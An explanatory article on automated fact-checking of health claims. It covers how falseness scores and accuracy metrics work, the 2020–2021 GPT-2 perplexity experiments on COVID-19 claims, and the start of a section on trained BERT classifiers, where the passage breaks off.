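# Automated fact-checking of health claims with language models: how falseness is scored and how well it works

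## What a falseness score is and how its accuracy is measured

Automated fact-checking uses software to judge whether statements are true. Since 2020, much of the work on health has relied on language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next. Such a system takes in a claim, which is a single checkable statement such as "garlic cures COVID-19", and returns either a verdict (true, false, supported, refuted) or a falseness score, which is higher when the claim is more likely, or more clearly, false. The operator can turn scores into verdicts by setting a threshold and calling every claim that scores above it false.

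### Why researchers turned to automation

The number of English-language fact-checks on COVID-19 rose by more than 900% between January and March 2020, according to the Reuters Institute's spring 2020 factsheet, *Types, sources, and claims of COVID-19 misinformation*. The factsheet adds that misinformation almost certainly grew faster, because fact-checkers cannot check everything. Fact-checking projects were few. *Annual census finds nearly 300 fact-checking projects around the world* (Stencel, 2020) counted at least 290 active projects in 83 countries that June. The Duke Reporters' Lab, which runs the census, has since revised the 2020 figure to 421, and its *2025 census* lists 443.

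A professional can take several hours or even days to check a single claim (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking*, 2021). The largest joint fact-checking effort of the pandemic was an alliance of 99 organisations hosted by Poynter, a journalism institute. In January 2021, Poynter reported that the alliance had gathered more than 10,300 fact-checks in twelve months, or about 28 a day. The Pan American Health Organization put the number of tweets containing coronavirus terms in March 2020 alone at about 550 million, or roughly 18 million a day. Most of those tweets needed no checking, but if only one in a thousand had carried a claim worth checking, that would have been 18,000 a day.

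Fact-checkers also repeated some of each other's work. First Draft reports in *The first six months of the pandemic* that fact-checkers in Sri Lanka, Germany, Guatemala, Taiwan, Poland, Argentina and the UK each dealt with the rumour that helicopters were spraying disinfectant over cities. Software could save much of this effort by matching new posts to existing fact-checks, which is easier than judging a claim nobody has checked. Matching fails when the claim is new or the old fact-check is out of date. In *COVID-19 Misinformation Detection*, Kolluri, Liu and Murthy (2022) argue for better automated methods because there is more misinformation than fact-checkers can handle.

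### From a post to a verdict

Guo and colleagues divide automated fact-checking into claim detection, evidence retrieval and claim verification. An invented example of a post to check is "Stay safe everyone. My cousin is a nurse and she says antibiotics kill the coronavirus."

Claim detection picks out the part worth checking, in this case "antibiotics kill the virus that causes COVID-19". That claim is checkable and matters to strangers. "Stay safe everyone" makes no claim. The cousin may be a nurse, but outside evidence is unlikely to settle that, and few people would care.

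The retrieval step then searches a collection of documents, such as medical papers or a health agency's pages, for passages relevant to the claim. In this example, it should find a passage saying that antibiotics work against bacteria but not viruses.

In the last step, the system compares the claim with the passage and gives a verdict, in this case "refuted". Researchers usually treat this as textual entailment, the problem of deciding whether one text supports or contradicts another. Shared vocabulary is not enough to decide this, because the opposite claim, that antibiotics do not kill the virus, would bring up the same passages but should be judged "supported". Many systems also have a third verdict, not enough information (NEI), for claims that the available evidence neither supports nor refutes. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) describes the same sequence and adds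 an optional written justification at the end.

Guo and colleagues prefer "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false" for these systems, because the system often does not assess the evidence itself. If the collection contains a bad paper, a claim that agrees with it is labeled "supported". Other systems skip retrieval and judge the claim from its wording or from what the model learned in training. They are faster and need no document collection, but wording is a poor guide when a falsehood is well written. Nan (2026), in *Generative AI and health misinformation*, describes newer chatbot workflows in which a model identifies the claim, retrieves evidence, evaluates it and reports how certain the judgment is.

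### Four things a score can mean

Researchers and users may read a number such as 0.8 beside a claim as that reported certainty or as one of at least three other quantities.

It may be a probability: of many claims with this score, about 80% are false. It may be a degree of falseness, which places a claim on a scale from accurate to wholly wrong. If the incubation period of a disease is at most 14 days, a post that gives 15 is slightly wrong and a post that gives a year is absurd, yet the probability of being false is the same for both. The number may also express the balance of the evidence, meaning how far the retrieved documents lean against the claim. Or it may be the model's confidence in its own verdict, whichever verdict that is. (None of the four measures how much harm a claim would do.)

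These all agree on the claim about antibiotics, so nobody needs to distinguish them there. They differ when evidence is thin, as it was for the claim that regularly rinsing the nose with saline prevents infection with the new coronavirus. In early 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) addressed that claim in a text that the UN refugee agency (UNHCR) reproduces on its *Myth busters* page. It said that limited evidence suggested rinsing speeds recovery from the common cold, but nobody had shown that it prevents respiratory infections. The numbers below are invented, but each is a defensible reading of that evidence.

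| Meaning of the score | Value for the saline claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the claim is false | 0.8 | Most home remedies that people propose against a new virus do not work |
| Degree of falseness | anywhere from 0.4 to 1 | If rinsing cut infections by a tenth, "prevents" would be an exaggeration; if it did nothing, the claim would be wholly wrong |
| Balance of evidence, from −1 (all for) to +1 (all against) | 0 | No study of this virus points in either direction |
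| Confidence in the verdict | 0.95 | The verdict is NEI, and the lack of studies is plain |

A system that can only answer "true" or "false" cannot represent the case in the last row. It may well return "false" with a confidence of 0.95 because the sentence resembles the home-remedy myths in its training data. A reader would then mistake the model's confidence in its answer for strong evidence about saline.

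Calling the saline claim false requires evidence against it, such as a large trial in which people who rinsed caught the virus as often as people who did not, while calling it unproven requires only that nobody has run such a trial. Public health messages often blur this distinction. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health says in a list of myths that "it is not true" that garlic or saline helps prevent infection, but the reason it gives is that there is no evidence that either has protected anyone. This is reasonable as advice to the public, since people who trust garlic may neglect other precautions, but as a label for training or testing software it overstates what was known. The Social Media Lab, a Canadian research group, argues in *A Simplified Fact-checking Rating System* that "unproven" should stand outside the scale of falsehood, because the rating describes what a fact-checker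 could not establish.

A balance of zero can mean either that there is no evidence or that there is evidence on both sides. Climate-FEVER, a dataset of 1,535 claims about climate, has separate labels for these cases, with 474 claims under "not enough information" (NEI) and 153 under "disputed". HealthFC contains 750 everyday health claims that medical experts judged using clinical trials and systematic reviews. The experts found 202 claims supported and 125 refuted, and graded the strength of the evidence for each of these verdicts as low, medium or high. The other 423 claims, more than half, are NEI. Both sets of figures come from *OpenFC* (2026), which uses the two datasets as tests.

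### Who decides which claims are false

Researchers measure accuracy by comparing a system's verdicts with labels assigned by someone else. An accuracy of 90% means that the verdicts matched 90% of those labels. Some sources put more work into their labels than others.

The most common labels come from professional fact-checkers. Kotonya and Toni (2020), in *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking for Public Health Claims*, collected 11,832 claims from sites such as Snopes and PolitiFact, together with health headlines from two news agencies and items from a site that reviews health journalism. The main strength of fact-checkers' labels is that a journalist has looked into each claim. But journalists pick claims that already look suspicious, so the claims aren't representative of what people see online.

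Health agencies' myth lists are another source of labels. In *Misinformation Has High Perplexity*, Lee, Bang and colleagues (2020) built a test set of 142 COVID-19 claims from the WHO, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the website Medical News Today. In *Detecting Misleading Information on COVID-19*, Elhadad, Li and Gebali (2020) used material from the WHO, UNICEF and the United Nations, along with fact-checking sites, reasoning that reliable sources should ensure valid data. Such labels are only as accurate as the agency's knowledge when it published them.

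The easiest method is to label articles by their outlet's reputation. A researcher sorts news sites into reliable and unreliable ones and gives every article its site's label, without checking any claims. Guo and colleagues object that an article is rarely true or false throughout, and that human fact-checkers seldom rate one that way. The Reuters Institute's sample supports their objection, since 59% of the misinformation in it reworked existing and often true information, and only 38% was completely fabricated.

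Expert annotation is slow, so the datasets are small. *Check-COVID* (Wang, Harwood and colleagues, 2023), for example, pairs 1,504 claims with sentences from journal articles. Journalists wrote some of the claims, and the annotators wrote the rest. Some health datasets label stance rather than truth. COVID-Lies, listed in *A Scoping Review of Natural Language Processing in Addressing Medically Inaccurate Information* (Sun, Yim and colleagues, 2025), uses the labels "agree", "disagree" and "no stance".

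Researchers usually have to simplify the ratings, whatever their source. PolitiFact grades statements on a six-step scale, which Lee and colleagues write as "pants-fire", "false", "barely-true", "half-true", "mostly-true" and "true". For a second test set, they took 340 COVID-19 claims from the site and merged the lowest three grades into "false" (263 claims) and the highest three into "true" (77 claims). This gives the neighbouring grades "barely-true" and "half-true" opposite labels, and gives "half-true" and "true" the same label. Guo and colleagues point out that many half-true ratings belong to compound statements with one true part and one false part, so neither label is right for them.

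Fact-checkers use so many different ratings that a step like this is hard to avoid. The Social Media Lab reviewed 6,593 fact-checked COVID-19 claims from 2020 and found 99 different labels that amounted to "false", 51 for "misleading", 16 for "unproven" and 15 for "true".

Claims without a settled answer suffer most from the simplification, and each group of researchers has its own way with them:

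- Lee and colleagues labelled them false. Their set includes the myth that the virus would die off in warmer spring weather, although by their own account some of the myths were unverifiable at the time.
- An earlier dataset that Guo and colleagues describe merged "unproven", "undetermined" and "mixture" into NEI.
- *Using Persuasive Writing Strategies to Explain and Detect Health Misinformation* (2022) began with 599 health claims and removed the 215 unproven ones.
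- *Comparing Knowledge Sources for Open-Domain Scientific Claim Verification* (2024) left out every NEI claim, which shrank HealthFC from 750 claims to 327.
- *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) kept NEI but dropped 383 "inconclusive" clinical claims, because the system under test had no such output.

Dropping these claims makes a test easier than real use, where people often ask about unsettled questions. Labelling them false is worse, because a system is then marked correct for calling an unsettled claim false. The meaning of NEI also differs between datasets. In SciFact, a widely used set of scientific claims, it means that the dataset's own document collection contains no evidence, while in HealthFC it means that clinical trials have reached no conclusion.

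### The measures, on one small example

Suppose a test set of 100 claims, of which 20 are false, and a system with these results:

| | System answers "false" | System answers "true" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim is false | 15 | 5 (misses) | 20 |
| Claim is true | 10 (false alarms) | 70 | 80 |

Accuracy is the share of correct verdicts, here (15 + 70) / 100 = 85%. That is only 5 points above the constant-answer baseline, which is the accuracy of giving every claim the most common label. On this set, labeling every claim "true" scores 80%.

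Precision is the share of flagged claims that are false: 15 / 25 = 60%. Recall is the share of false claims that the system flags: 15 / 20 = 75%. Lowering the threshold tends to raise recall and reduce precision, since it produces fewer misses and more false alarms. Lee and colleagues speak of a system's "strictness" and regard misses as the more dangerous error. Nan considers both errors important, because a miss can let harmful advice spread and a false alarm can suppress sound health information and reduce trust.

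F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which for the false claims gives 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35 = 67%. It is low whenever precision or recall is low. For the true claims, precision is 70 / 75 and recall is 70 / 80, so F1 is 90%. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average over the classes, here 78%, so the 20 false claims and the 80 true ones, as groups, count equally. Always answering "true" gives 80% accuracy, but an F1 of 0 on false claims and a macro-F1 of 44%.

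Published results on Lee and colleagues' 340 PolitiFact claims, 77 of which are true, show the same effect. Two classifiers given only 10 or 100 training examples scored 22.6% accuracy, 18.5% macro-F1 and 0% F1 on false claims, exactly the scores for answering "true" every time. Answering "false" every time would have given 77.4% accuracy.

The gap can be wider still with three verdicts. The benchmark in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* holds 2,035 claims, of which only 152 contradict their source document. A system that labels all 152 as "not enough evidence" and every other claim correctly would have an accuracy of 92.5% and a macro-F1 of about 64%, but it would never catch a refuted claim. The same accuracy on two datasets also doesn't mean equal performance, because their baselines can differ. According to the label shares in *Small LLMs for Biomedical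 Claim Verification* (2026), the most common label covers 48.8% of the training claims in SciFact and 41.5% in HealthVer, a set of health claims.

Calibration is how closely a system's confidence in its verdicts matches how often they are right. If a system gives 200 verdicts at 90% confidence and 150 of them are right, it is right 75% of the time and overconfident by 15 percentage points. Good calibration alone does not make a system useful. If 5% of posts are false, a program that assigns every post a 5% probability of being false is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish false posts from true ones.

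### What happens when most posts are true

All these figures depend somewhat on the mix of claims in the test, and precision depends on it heavily. The base rate is the share of false claims among all the claims a system processes. Suppose a system checks 10,000 posts, of which 5% are false, and is right on 95% of the false posts and 95% of the true ones. The 5% is only illustrative, since measured shares vary with the platform and the definition of misinformation.

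In a set of 10,000 posts, 500 are false and 9,500 are true. The system flags 475 of the false posts and misses 25. It passes 9,025 of the true posts and wrongly flags 475, so half of its 950 flags are wrong. Its accuracy is 95%, the same as it would get by calling every post true.

In general, if *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *a* the share of true posts that the system wrongly flags, then

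precision = *r* × *b* / (*r* × *b* + *a* × (1 − *b*)).

With *r* at 0.95 and *a* at 0.05, precision is 95% when half of the posts are false, 50% when 5% are false, and 16% when 1% are false. The same system would reach 98% on a test set like the PolitiFact claims, where 77% are false. Confidence scores have the same problem. If developers calibrate a score on an evenly split test set, it will overstate the chance that a flagged post is false once the system runs on ordinary traffic. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) connects the problem to the base-rate fallacy, which is judging a test result without considering how common the condition is.

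Outside health, *HALLMARK* (2026) evaluates language models that look for faulty references in scientific papers, where nearly all references are sound. If 2% of references were faulty, about 24 of every 25 that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 flagged would be false alarms. Some models that flagged references more readily found at least 89% of the faulty ones, but their precision was even lower because they also flagged more sound ones.

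In the example with 10,000 posts, wrongly flagging fewer true posts would improve precision more than raising recall would. Perfect recall would add only 25 correct flags and leave precision at about 51%. For nine flags in ten to be correct at the original recall, the number of true posts wrongly flagged would have to fall from 475 to 53, or from 5% of true posts to about 0.6%.

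## Perplexity as a measure of falseness: the 2020 GPT-2 experiments

When COVID-19 appeared, there were almost no labelled claims about it on which to train a classifier. In 2020, Lee and colleagues proposed a falseness score meant to work without them. It uses perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. Developers normally use perplexity to compare models, since a better model assigns a higher probability to ordinary text, but Lee and colleagues reinterpreted it as "a degree of falseness".

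The reasoning behind the experiments is that a false claim combines words that seldom occur together in reliable text. After "5G communication transmits", a model trained on such text gives the word "information" a probability of 0.7 and "COVID-19" a probability of 0.0002. The false ending should therefore raise the perplexity of the sentence.

### How the system computes the score

A language model such as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, processes a text from left to right. It gives each token (a word or a piece of a word) a probability based on the tokens before it. If these probabilities are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

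perplexity = (1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ))^(1/*n*).

The lowest possible perplexity is 1, which occurs when every token in the text has a probability of 1. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to a choice among 20 equally likely tokens at every step.

Taking the *n*th root makes texts of different lengths comparable, but it also makes a single error count for less in a longer text. Suppose the first three tokens of a four-token sentence each have an invented probability of 0.1. If the fourth is "information", with a probability of 0.7, the perplexity is 6.1. If it is "COVID-19", with a probability of 0.0002, the perplexity is 47.3. In a ten-token sentence where the other nine tokens each have a probability of 0.1, the same swap raises the perplexity only from 8.2 to 18.6.

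The system first looks for evidence. For scientific claims, it searches CORD-19, a collection of over 59,000 scholarly articles on coronaviruses. For claims from PolitiFact, it searches the background material that the site's journalists gathered, excluding the paragraph justifying their rating. It picks the ten sentences that best match the claim by TF-IDF, a method that counts shared words and gives rare words more weight. Four rules then remove questions, exact copies of the claim, statements by the person who made it, and quotations from unreliable sources such as social media posts. The system keeps the best three sentences that remain.

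The method needs these filtering rules because training a model on the words of a false claim makes the model assign that claim a higher probability. For the false claim that the coronavirus had reached Mississippi and was airborne, the search first returned a sentence quoting a Facebook post with the same wording. After filtering, it instead returned a sentence reporting that the state seemed to have no confirmed cases.

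Lee and colleagues then pooled the evidence sentences for all the claims in the batch and continued GPT-2's training on them, a step called fine-tuning. They used the smallest version, with 117 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). OpenAI had trained it before the pandemic, so anything specific it contained about COVID-19 came from the evidence. The fine-tuning data did not include the claims or their labels.

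Finally, the system computes each claim's perplexity and calls the claim false if it is above a threshold. This step does use labels. Lee and colleagues set the threshold by four-fold cross-validation, in which researchers typically tune a setting on three quarters of the data, test it on the remaining quarter, and repeat until every quarter has been used for testing. The thresholds were 15, 24, 17 and 20 for the scientific claims and 18, 19, 17 and 22 for the PolitiFact claims. They also tried between 1 and 20 training passes over the evidence and reported five, which gave the best results. Choosing a setting by its test results tends to make a system look somewhat better than it would be on new claims.

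### What the scores look like

Lee and colleagues list 27 scored claims, including these:

| Claim | Label | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Goods from abroad give their buyers COVID-19 (paraphrase) | false | 556.2 |
| Sunlight actually can kill the novel COVID-19 | false | 385.0 |
| 5G helps COVID-19 spread | false | 178.2 |
| Drinking alcohol protect you against COVID-19 and can be dangerous | false | 69.7 |
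| Taking extra amounts of Vitamin C can prevent COVID-19 | false | 42.0 |
| Avoid touching eyes, nose and mouth help prevent COVID-19 | true | 26.5 |
| SARS was more deadly but much less infectious than COVID-19 | true | 21.5 |
| Antibiotics does not work to kill COVID-19 virus | true | 17.2 |
| The most common symptoms of COVID-19 are fever, tiredness, and dry cough | true | 6.0 |
| COVID-19 spreads from person to person | true | 3.4 |

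In the full list, every false claim scores above every true one, and a threshold of 30 would separate them. The thresholds in the experiments were lower, which suggests that many false claims outside the list scored below 30. If the listed scores come from the same fine-tuned model as the test results, the advice about touching one's face would count as false at all four thresholds for scientific claims, and the claim about antibiotics would count as false at 15 and 17 but true at 20 and 24.

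The list also offers little evidence that the score measures how false a claim is. The sunlight claim scores almost twice as high as the claim that warm socks, mustard patches and goose fat on the chest are treatments (200.5), but few doctors would consider it twice as false. Lee and colleagues could have tested this idea properly with PolitiFact's six grades, but they merged the grades into two before testing.

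Wording may explain some of the differences. The claim about alcohol reads like a health warning with "does not" deleted, which makes it both false and ungrammatical. Its score of 69.7 could reflect either defect.

### Results against a constant answer

The first test set has 142 scientific claims, of which 101 are false, and the second has 340 PolitiFact claims, of which 263 are false. (Some of the labels have since gone out of date, and the developers of VerT5erini, a system that checks claims against scientific abstracts, later reused the first set.)

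Lee and colleagues compared their system with four trained classifiers, giving all four the same evidence at test time. HexaF was trained on FEVER, a large dataset of claims that annotators made by altering Wikipedia sentences. The other three were versions of BERT, a 2018 language model, trained on LIAR, a set of 12,800 older PolitiFact claims. LiarPlus was trained with journalists' written justifications as evidence, LiarPlusMeta also used background information such as the speaker's record, and LiarOurs was trained with evidence from the new search system. The row for always answering "false" is not in the 2020 paper and was calculated from the label counts.

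| System | Accuracy: scientific | Accuracy: PolitiFact | Macro-F1: scientific | Macro-F1: PolitiFact | F1, false claims: scientific | F1, false claims: PolitiFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 perplexity | 75.4% | 74.4% | 69.8% | 58.8% | 83.1% | 84.2% |
| Always "false" | 71.1% | 77.4% | 41.6% | 43.6% | 83.1% | 87.2% |
| HexaF | 64.8% | 46.6% | 58.1% | 37.9% | 74.8% | 61.2% |
| LiarOurs | 61.5% | 78.5% | 59.2% | 67.7% | 82.8% | 86.4% |
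| LiarPlus | 45.1% | 54.4% | 44.8% | 52.8% | 44.9% | 61.5% |
| LiarPlusMeta | 42.3% | 80.3% | 41.1% | 66.8% | 32.8% | 86.5% |

The figures published for LiarOurs, an accuracy of 61.5% and an F1 of 82.8% on false claims, cannot both be right. With that accuracy, F1 can be at most about 76%, and only if every correct verdict is "false".

Perplexity does very well on the scientific claims compared with the other systems. Its accuracy is 4.3 points higher than the constant answer's, or about six claims out of 142, but its F1 on false claims is no higher. On the PolitiFact claims, it is 3 points worse than the constant answer on both measures. The two best classifiers on those claims beat the constant answer's accuracy by 1 and 3 points, after training on thousands of similar claims from the same site.

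The macro-F1 figures are more favourable, but the constant answer is easy to beat on this measure. A stricter comparison is a system that calls claims false as often as the perplexity system does but picks them at random, which would have a macro-F1 of about 50% on either set. The perplexity system's 69.8% and 58.8% are both higher, so perplexity scores help distinguish true claims from false ones, though much less on the PolitiFact set.

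How much less becomes clearer from the number of errors. Lee and colleagues do not give counts of verdicts, but accuracy and F1 together determine them approximately:

| | False claims caught | True claims wrongly marked false |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific claims | about 86 of 101 (85%) | about 20 of 41 (49%) |
| PolitiFact claims | about 232 of 263 (88%) | about 56 of 77 (73%) |

The method wrongly flagged about half of the true scientific claims and nearly three quarters of the true PolitiFact claims. It would be of little use on ordinary posts. If 5% of posts were false and the rates for scientific claims held, about 8% of the flagged posts would be false, compared with 5% of posts picked at random. Lowering the threshold to miss fewer false claims, which was the priority for Lee and colleagues, would flag even more true ones.

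The results also depend on the filtering rules. Without them, macro-F1 falls from 69.8% to 56.3% on the scientific claims and from 58.9% to 50.6% on the PolitiFact claims, which is hardly better than random. Accuracy changes by less than a percentage point in either case.

The perplexity system's advantage over trained classifiers lasts only while labels are scarce. With 500 labelled PolitiFact claims, LiarPlusMeta and LiarOurs had higher macro-F1 scores than the perplexity system, at 65.2% and 59.4%, but they needed the full 10,000 to overtake it in accuracy. Lee and colleagues designed the method for the first weeks of an outbreak, when nobody has 500 labelled claims.

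### The 2021 version: evidence in front of the claim

Fine-tuning is awkward in practice because new evidence requires more training. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2021) dropped it in *Towards Few-Shot Fact-Checking via Perplexity*. Instead, they place the evidence directly before the claim and run both through an unchanged model. They calculate perplexity over only the claim's tokens, but those tokens' probabilities depend on the evidence. The system learns only a threshold between 0 and 1,000, from 2, 10 or 50 labelled examples. It labels each claim "supported" or "unsupported", and "unsupported" covers both refuted claims and claims with no evidence.

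To motivate the method, Lee and colleagues scored a few sentences with GPT-2 without giving it any evidence. "Washing hands helps the spread of diseases" had a perplexity of 201.10, and the same sentence with "prevents" had 96.74. If each sentence counts as seven tokens, the "helps" version is about 170 times less probable. Familiar wording alone could account for the gap, though, because "helps the spread of" is also an unusual phrase after "washing hands". Both scores are far above the 2020 thresholds of 15 to 24, but a threshold is valid only for the model and setup it was tuned on.

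The new tests used an enlarged scientific set of 172 claims (101 unsupported, 71 supported), the same 340 PolitiFact claims, renamed Covid19-Social, and 6,666 claims from FEVER, split evenly between the two classes. Each cell gives accuracy, then macro-F1, for the smallest GPT-2, averaged over three random choices of examples.

| Test set | Constant answer | 2 examples | 10 examples | 50 examples |
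|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific | 58.7% / 37.0% | 66.8% / 64.4% | 73.0% / 68.6% | 74.7% / 73.8% |
| Social (PolitiFact) | 77.4% / 43.6% | 62.6% / 53.6% | 71.2% / 55.1% | 73.6% / 59.9% |
| FEVER | 50.0% / 33.3% | 61.9% / 57.5% | 62.8% / 57.0% | 67.5% / 64.7% |

Lee and colleagues write that their classifiers "outperform all Major Class baselines across all tasks in all settings", where "Major Class" means giving every claim the same answer. This is correct for macro-F1, but their table contradicts it for accuracy. On the PolitiFact claims, GPT-2 is less accurate than this baseline with 2, 10 and 50 examples. The three larger versions of GPT-2 are also less accurate than the baseline with 50 examples, at 72.8% to 75.4%.

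The shortfall is more striking because the PolitiFact evidence was better in 2021, when the researchers used the journalists' justifications as evidence. In 2020 they had left these out so that the system would not see a verdict on the claim it was judging.

On the scientific set, the method looks better than before, mainly because the set is more balanced. Accuracy with 50 examples is close to the 2020 figure, but the additional true claims lower the accuracy of always giving the same answer from 71.1% to 58.7%. The method's margin over that baseline therefore grows from 4 points to 16. The largest version of GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, reaches 78.2% accuracy.

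Lee and colleagues also tested the largest GPT-2 without evidence, again choosing a threshold from 50 examples. On FEVER, accuracy fell from 73.7% to 56.7%, not far above chance. On the scientific COVID-19 claims, it fell only from 78.2% to 73.4%. GPT-2 contained nothing about COVID-19, so most of its success on these claims must have come from something other than knowledge of the disease. Some may have come from general medical knowledge, since advice about coughs and hand washing is older than the pandemic. Some may have come from differences in style between myths and official facts. FEVER offers fewer stylistic clues because annotators produced its true and false claims in much the same way.

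Lee and colleagues also suggest using the score to choose which claims human fact-checkers see first, without giving verdicts. When they ranked claims by perplexity, more than 80% of the top claims in both COVID-19 sets were unsupported, regardless of how many top claims they counted. In a random order, about 59% would be unsupported in the scientific set, so the ranking would save fact-checkers some work there. In the PolitiFact set, a random order would already give 77%.

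### Odd wording and negation

Lee and colleagues describe two kinds of error in the 2020 system. The first affects true claims written in unusual language. One social media comment about a company that profited from COVID-19 tests was labelled true but had extremely high perplexity. It misspells the company's name and ends in a sarcastic fragment. Perplexity rises with anything improbable in a text, including typing errors, slang and rare names. Lee and colleagues leave separating these effects from falseness to future work.

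The second error arises when the evidence sentence negates a false claim in nearly the same words. For the claim that ibuprofen worsens COVID-19 symptoms, the best match was a sentence saying that no current evidence indicated this. Fine-tuning on that sentence strengthens the model's association between "ibuprofen", "worsens" and "COVID-19", which lowers the perplexity of the false claim. This is a serious weakness in a fact-checker because the best evidence against a false claim is often an explicit denial.

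In their 2021 paper, Lee and colleagues tested negation directly by pairing each scientific claim with its opposite, so that "5G helps COVID-19 spread" also appeared with "does not help". They kept the evidence the same and reversed the label. With a threshold set from two examples, accuracy fell from 66.8% to 53.0%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, since every pair contains one supported and one unsupported claim. The two perplexities in a pair differed by 122 on average, but this is an absolute difference, so it shows that adding "not" changes the score without showing whether the unsupported claim gets the higher one.

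Later work on a much larger model found that when statements were negated, the false ones tended to be more probable than the true ones. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) measured how the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to simple statements correlates with their truth. The correlation was 0.85 for statements placing a city in a country and 0.95 for translations of Spanish words. Inserting "not" into the statements changed the correlations to −0.63 and −0.89. In the paper's example, the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is still France, so the most probable statement is false.

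### Truth or familiarity

These correlations are consistent with the idea that a model assigns higher probabilities to more familiar combinations of words. Familiar combinations are often true, because people usually write that Paris is in France, and in those cases perplexity works as a measure of falseness. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) uses token probability to measure the familiarity of statements, including statements about which drugs treat which conditions. A false statement about a real drug still contains familiar words, and both true and false statements generally received higher probabilities than statements about fictional or invented things.

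*Factual Confidence of LLMs* (Mahaut, Aina and colleagues, 2024) tested how well probability separates true from false statements when the two differ in a single fact, such as a writer's country of birth. It used average log-probability, which ranks statements in the reverse order of perplexity. Across eight models, this measure was always better than chance but generally poor. A probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, scored 0.3 higher on average, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Mahaut and colleagues say log-probability did poorly because a sentence's probability also reflects how it is phrased.

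Whether a model trained on a mix of true and false text learns to favour the truth depends on the kind of errors in the text. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59% of the probability, compared with the 50% that would result from reproducing the training text. Smaller models did not favour the correct solution. When the errors followed one consistent rule, the correct solution generally had no advantage at any model size. Mathematics is very different from medicine, but a popular health myth resembles the consistent error more than the random one, since people repeat it in much the same form. *Truthful AI* (2021) similarly attributes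 the common falsehoods of GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, to the model's success at its training task, which is to imitate human writing.

New discoveries cause the opposite problem, because they can be true but unfamiliar. In *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, Zhang and Evans (2025) used five language models, including GPT-2, to compute the perplexity of more than two million scientific papers published after the models were trained. Papers on year-end lists of breakthroughs had higher perplexity on average than other papers, so a perplexity threshold would be more likely to label their findings false. Zhang and Evans mention the discovery that a bacterium plays a role in stomach ulcers, which scientists at first doubted.

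The spread of AI-written text weakens the method further. In *LLM-Generated Fake News Induces Truth Decay in News Ecosystem*, Hu, Sheng and colleagues (2025) found that human-written fake news had higher perplexity than real news, as the 2020 hypothesis predicts, but that fake news written by language models had lower perplexity than real news. Having a chatbot rewrite a false story can therefore make it score as more likely to be true.

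Most of these studies score statements without evidence. In both of their papers, Lee and colleagues defend the approach mainly on the grounds that it supplies evidence. Evidence helps on FEVER, but on COVID-19 claims it adds less than 5 points of accuracy for the largest GPT-2, and the negation test suggests that the model makes poor use of what the evidence states.

### Where the method is now

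Zeng and Zubiaga (2022), in *Aggregating Pairwise Semantic Differences for Few-Shot Claim Veracity Classification*, treat the 2021 version of the perplexity method as the state of the art when labels are scarce. They compare it with their own method, SEED, which averages the differences between claims and their evidence for each verdict. On the balanced FEVER claims, both methods were about 57% accurate with fewer than ten examples per class, and SEED was more accurate from ten examples on. This comparison used perplexity from BERT, which had usually done worse than GPT-2 in the 2021 tests. Zeng and Zubiaga also point out that the perplexity method can give only two verdicts, while SEED can separate refuted claims from those without enough evidence. Two years later, the few-shot comparison on SciFact in *MAPLE* (2024) included SEED and Llama-2 but no perplexity method.

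Perplexity is still used, mostly to look for errors in a model's own output. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as a simple and effective indicator of such errors. In *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval*, Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026) tested 18 methods for checking claims from any source, including perplexity, with three models on nine datasets. Methods based on output probabilities, such as perplexity, often did worse than methods that read a model's internal activations. Perplexity now serves as a baseline in such comparisons, and researchers who want a verdict on a health claim generally train a classifier or ask a chatbot.

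## Trained COVID-19 classifiers that report accuracy above 94 percent

A shortage of labelled COVID-19 claims motivated the perplexity method, but within about a year researchers could download thousands of posts and articles already marked true or false, which they used to train classifiers. These usually classify a text by its wording, without looking up evidence. Their published accuracies are often above 94%, compared with about 75% for perplexity, but most of these high accuracies were measured on test items that closely resemble the training items. On COVID-19 texts from other collections, such classifiers often do little better than guessing, and sometimes worse.

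### How a labelled post becomes a probability

Most of these systems start from the language model BERT or a variant such as RoBERTa. Unlike GPT-2, BERT was trained to predict hidden words from the text on both sides. This training captures a lot about how English works, but it includes no labels for which posts are false.

To turn BERT into a classifier, researchers add a small final layer. BERT converts a post into a list of numbers (768 of them in the standard version). The final layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a single score, *z*. A standard formula then turns the score into a probability:

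probability of "false" = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*)).

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a score of 2 gives 0.88, and a score of −2 gives 0.12.

During training, a program calculates a penalty for each post, equal to the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. If the classifier gives a post a 0.88 probability of being false, the penalty is 0.13 when the label is "false" and 2.12 when it is "true". The program adjusts the weights in the final layer, and usually those in BERT too, to reduce the penalty. It typically goes through the whole training set a few times.

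In this procedure, any feature of the text that predicts the label lowers the penalty, whether or not it has anything to do with medicine or the truth of the post. If every false post in the training set had an exclamation mark and no true post did, a classifier could label them all correctly by detecting exclamation marks. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut. The output is therefore best read as the probability that a post would be labeled "false" in a dataset like the training set.

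### A classifier trained on CoAID

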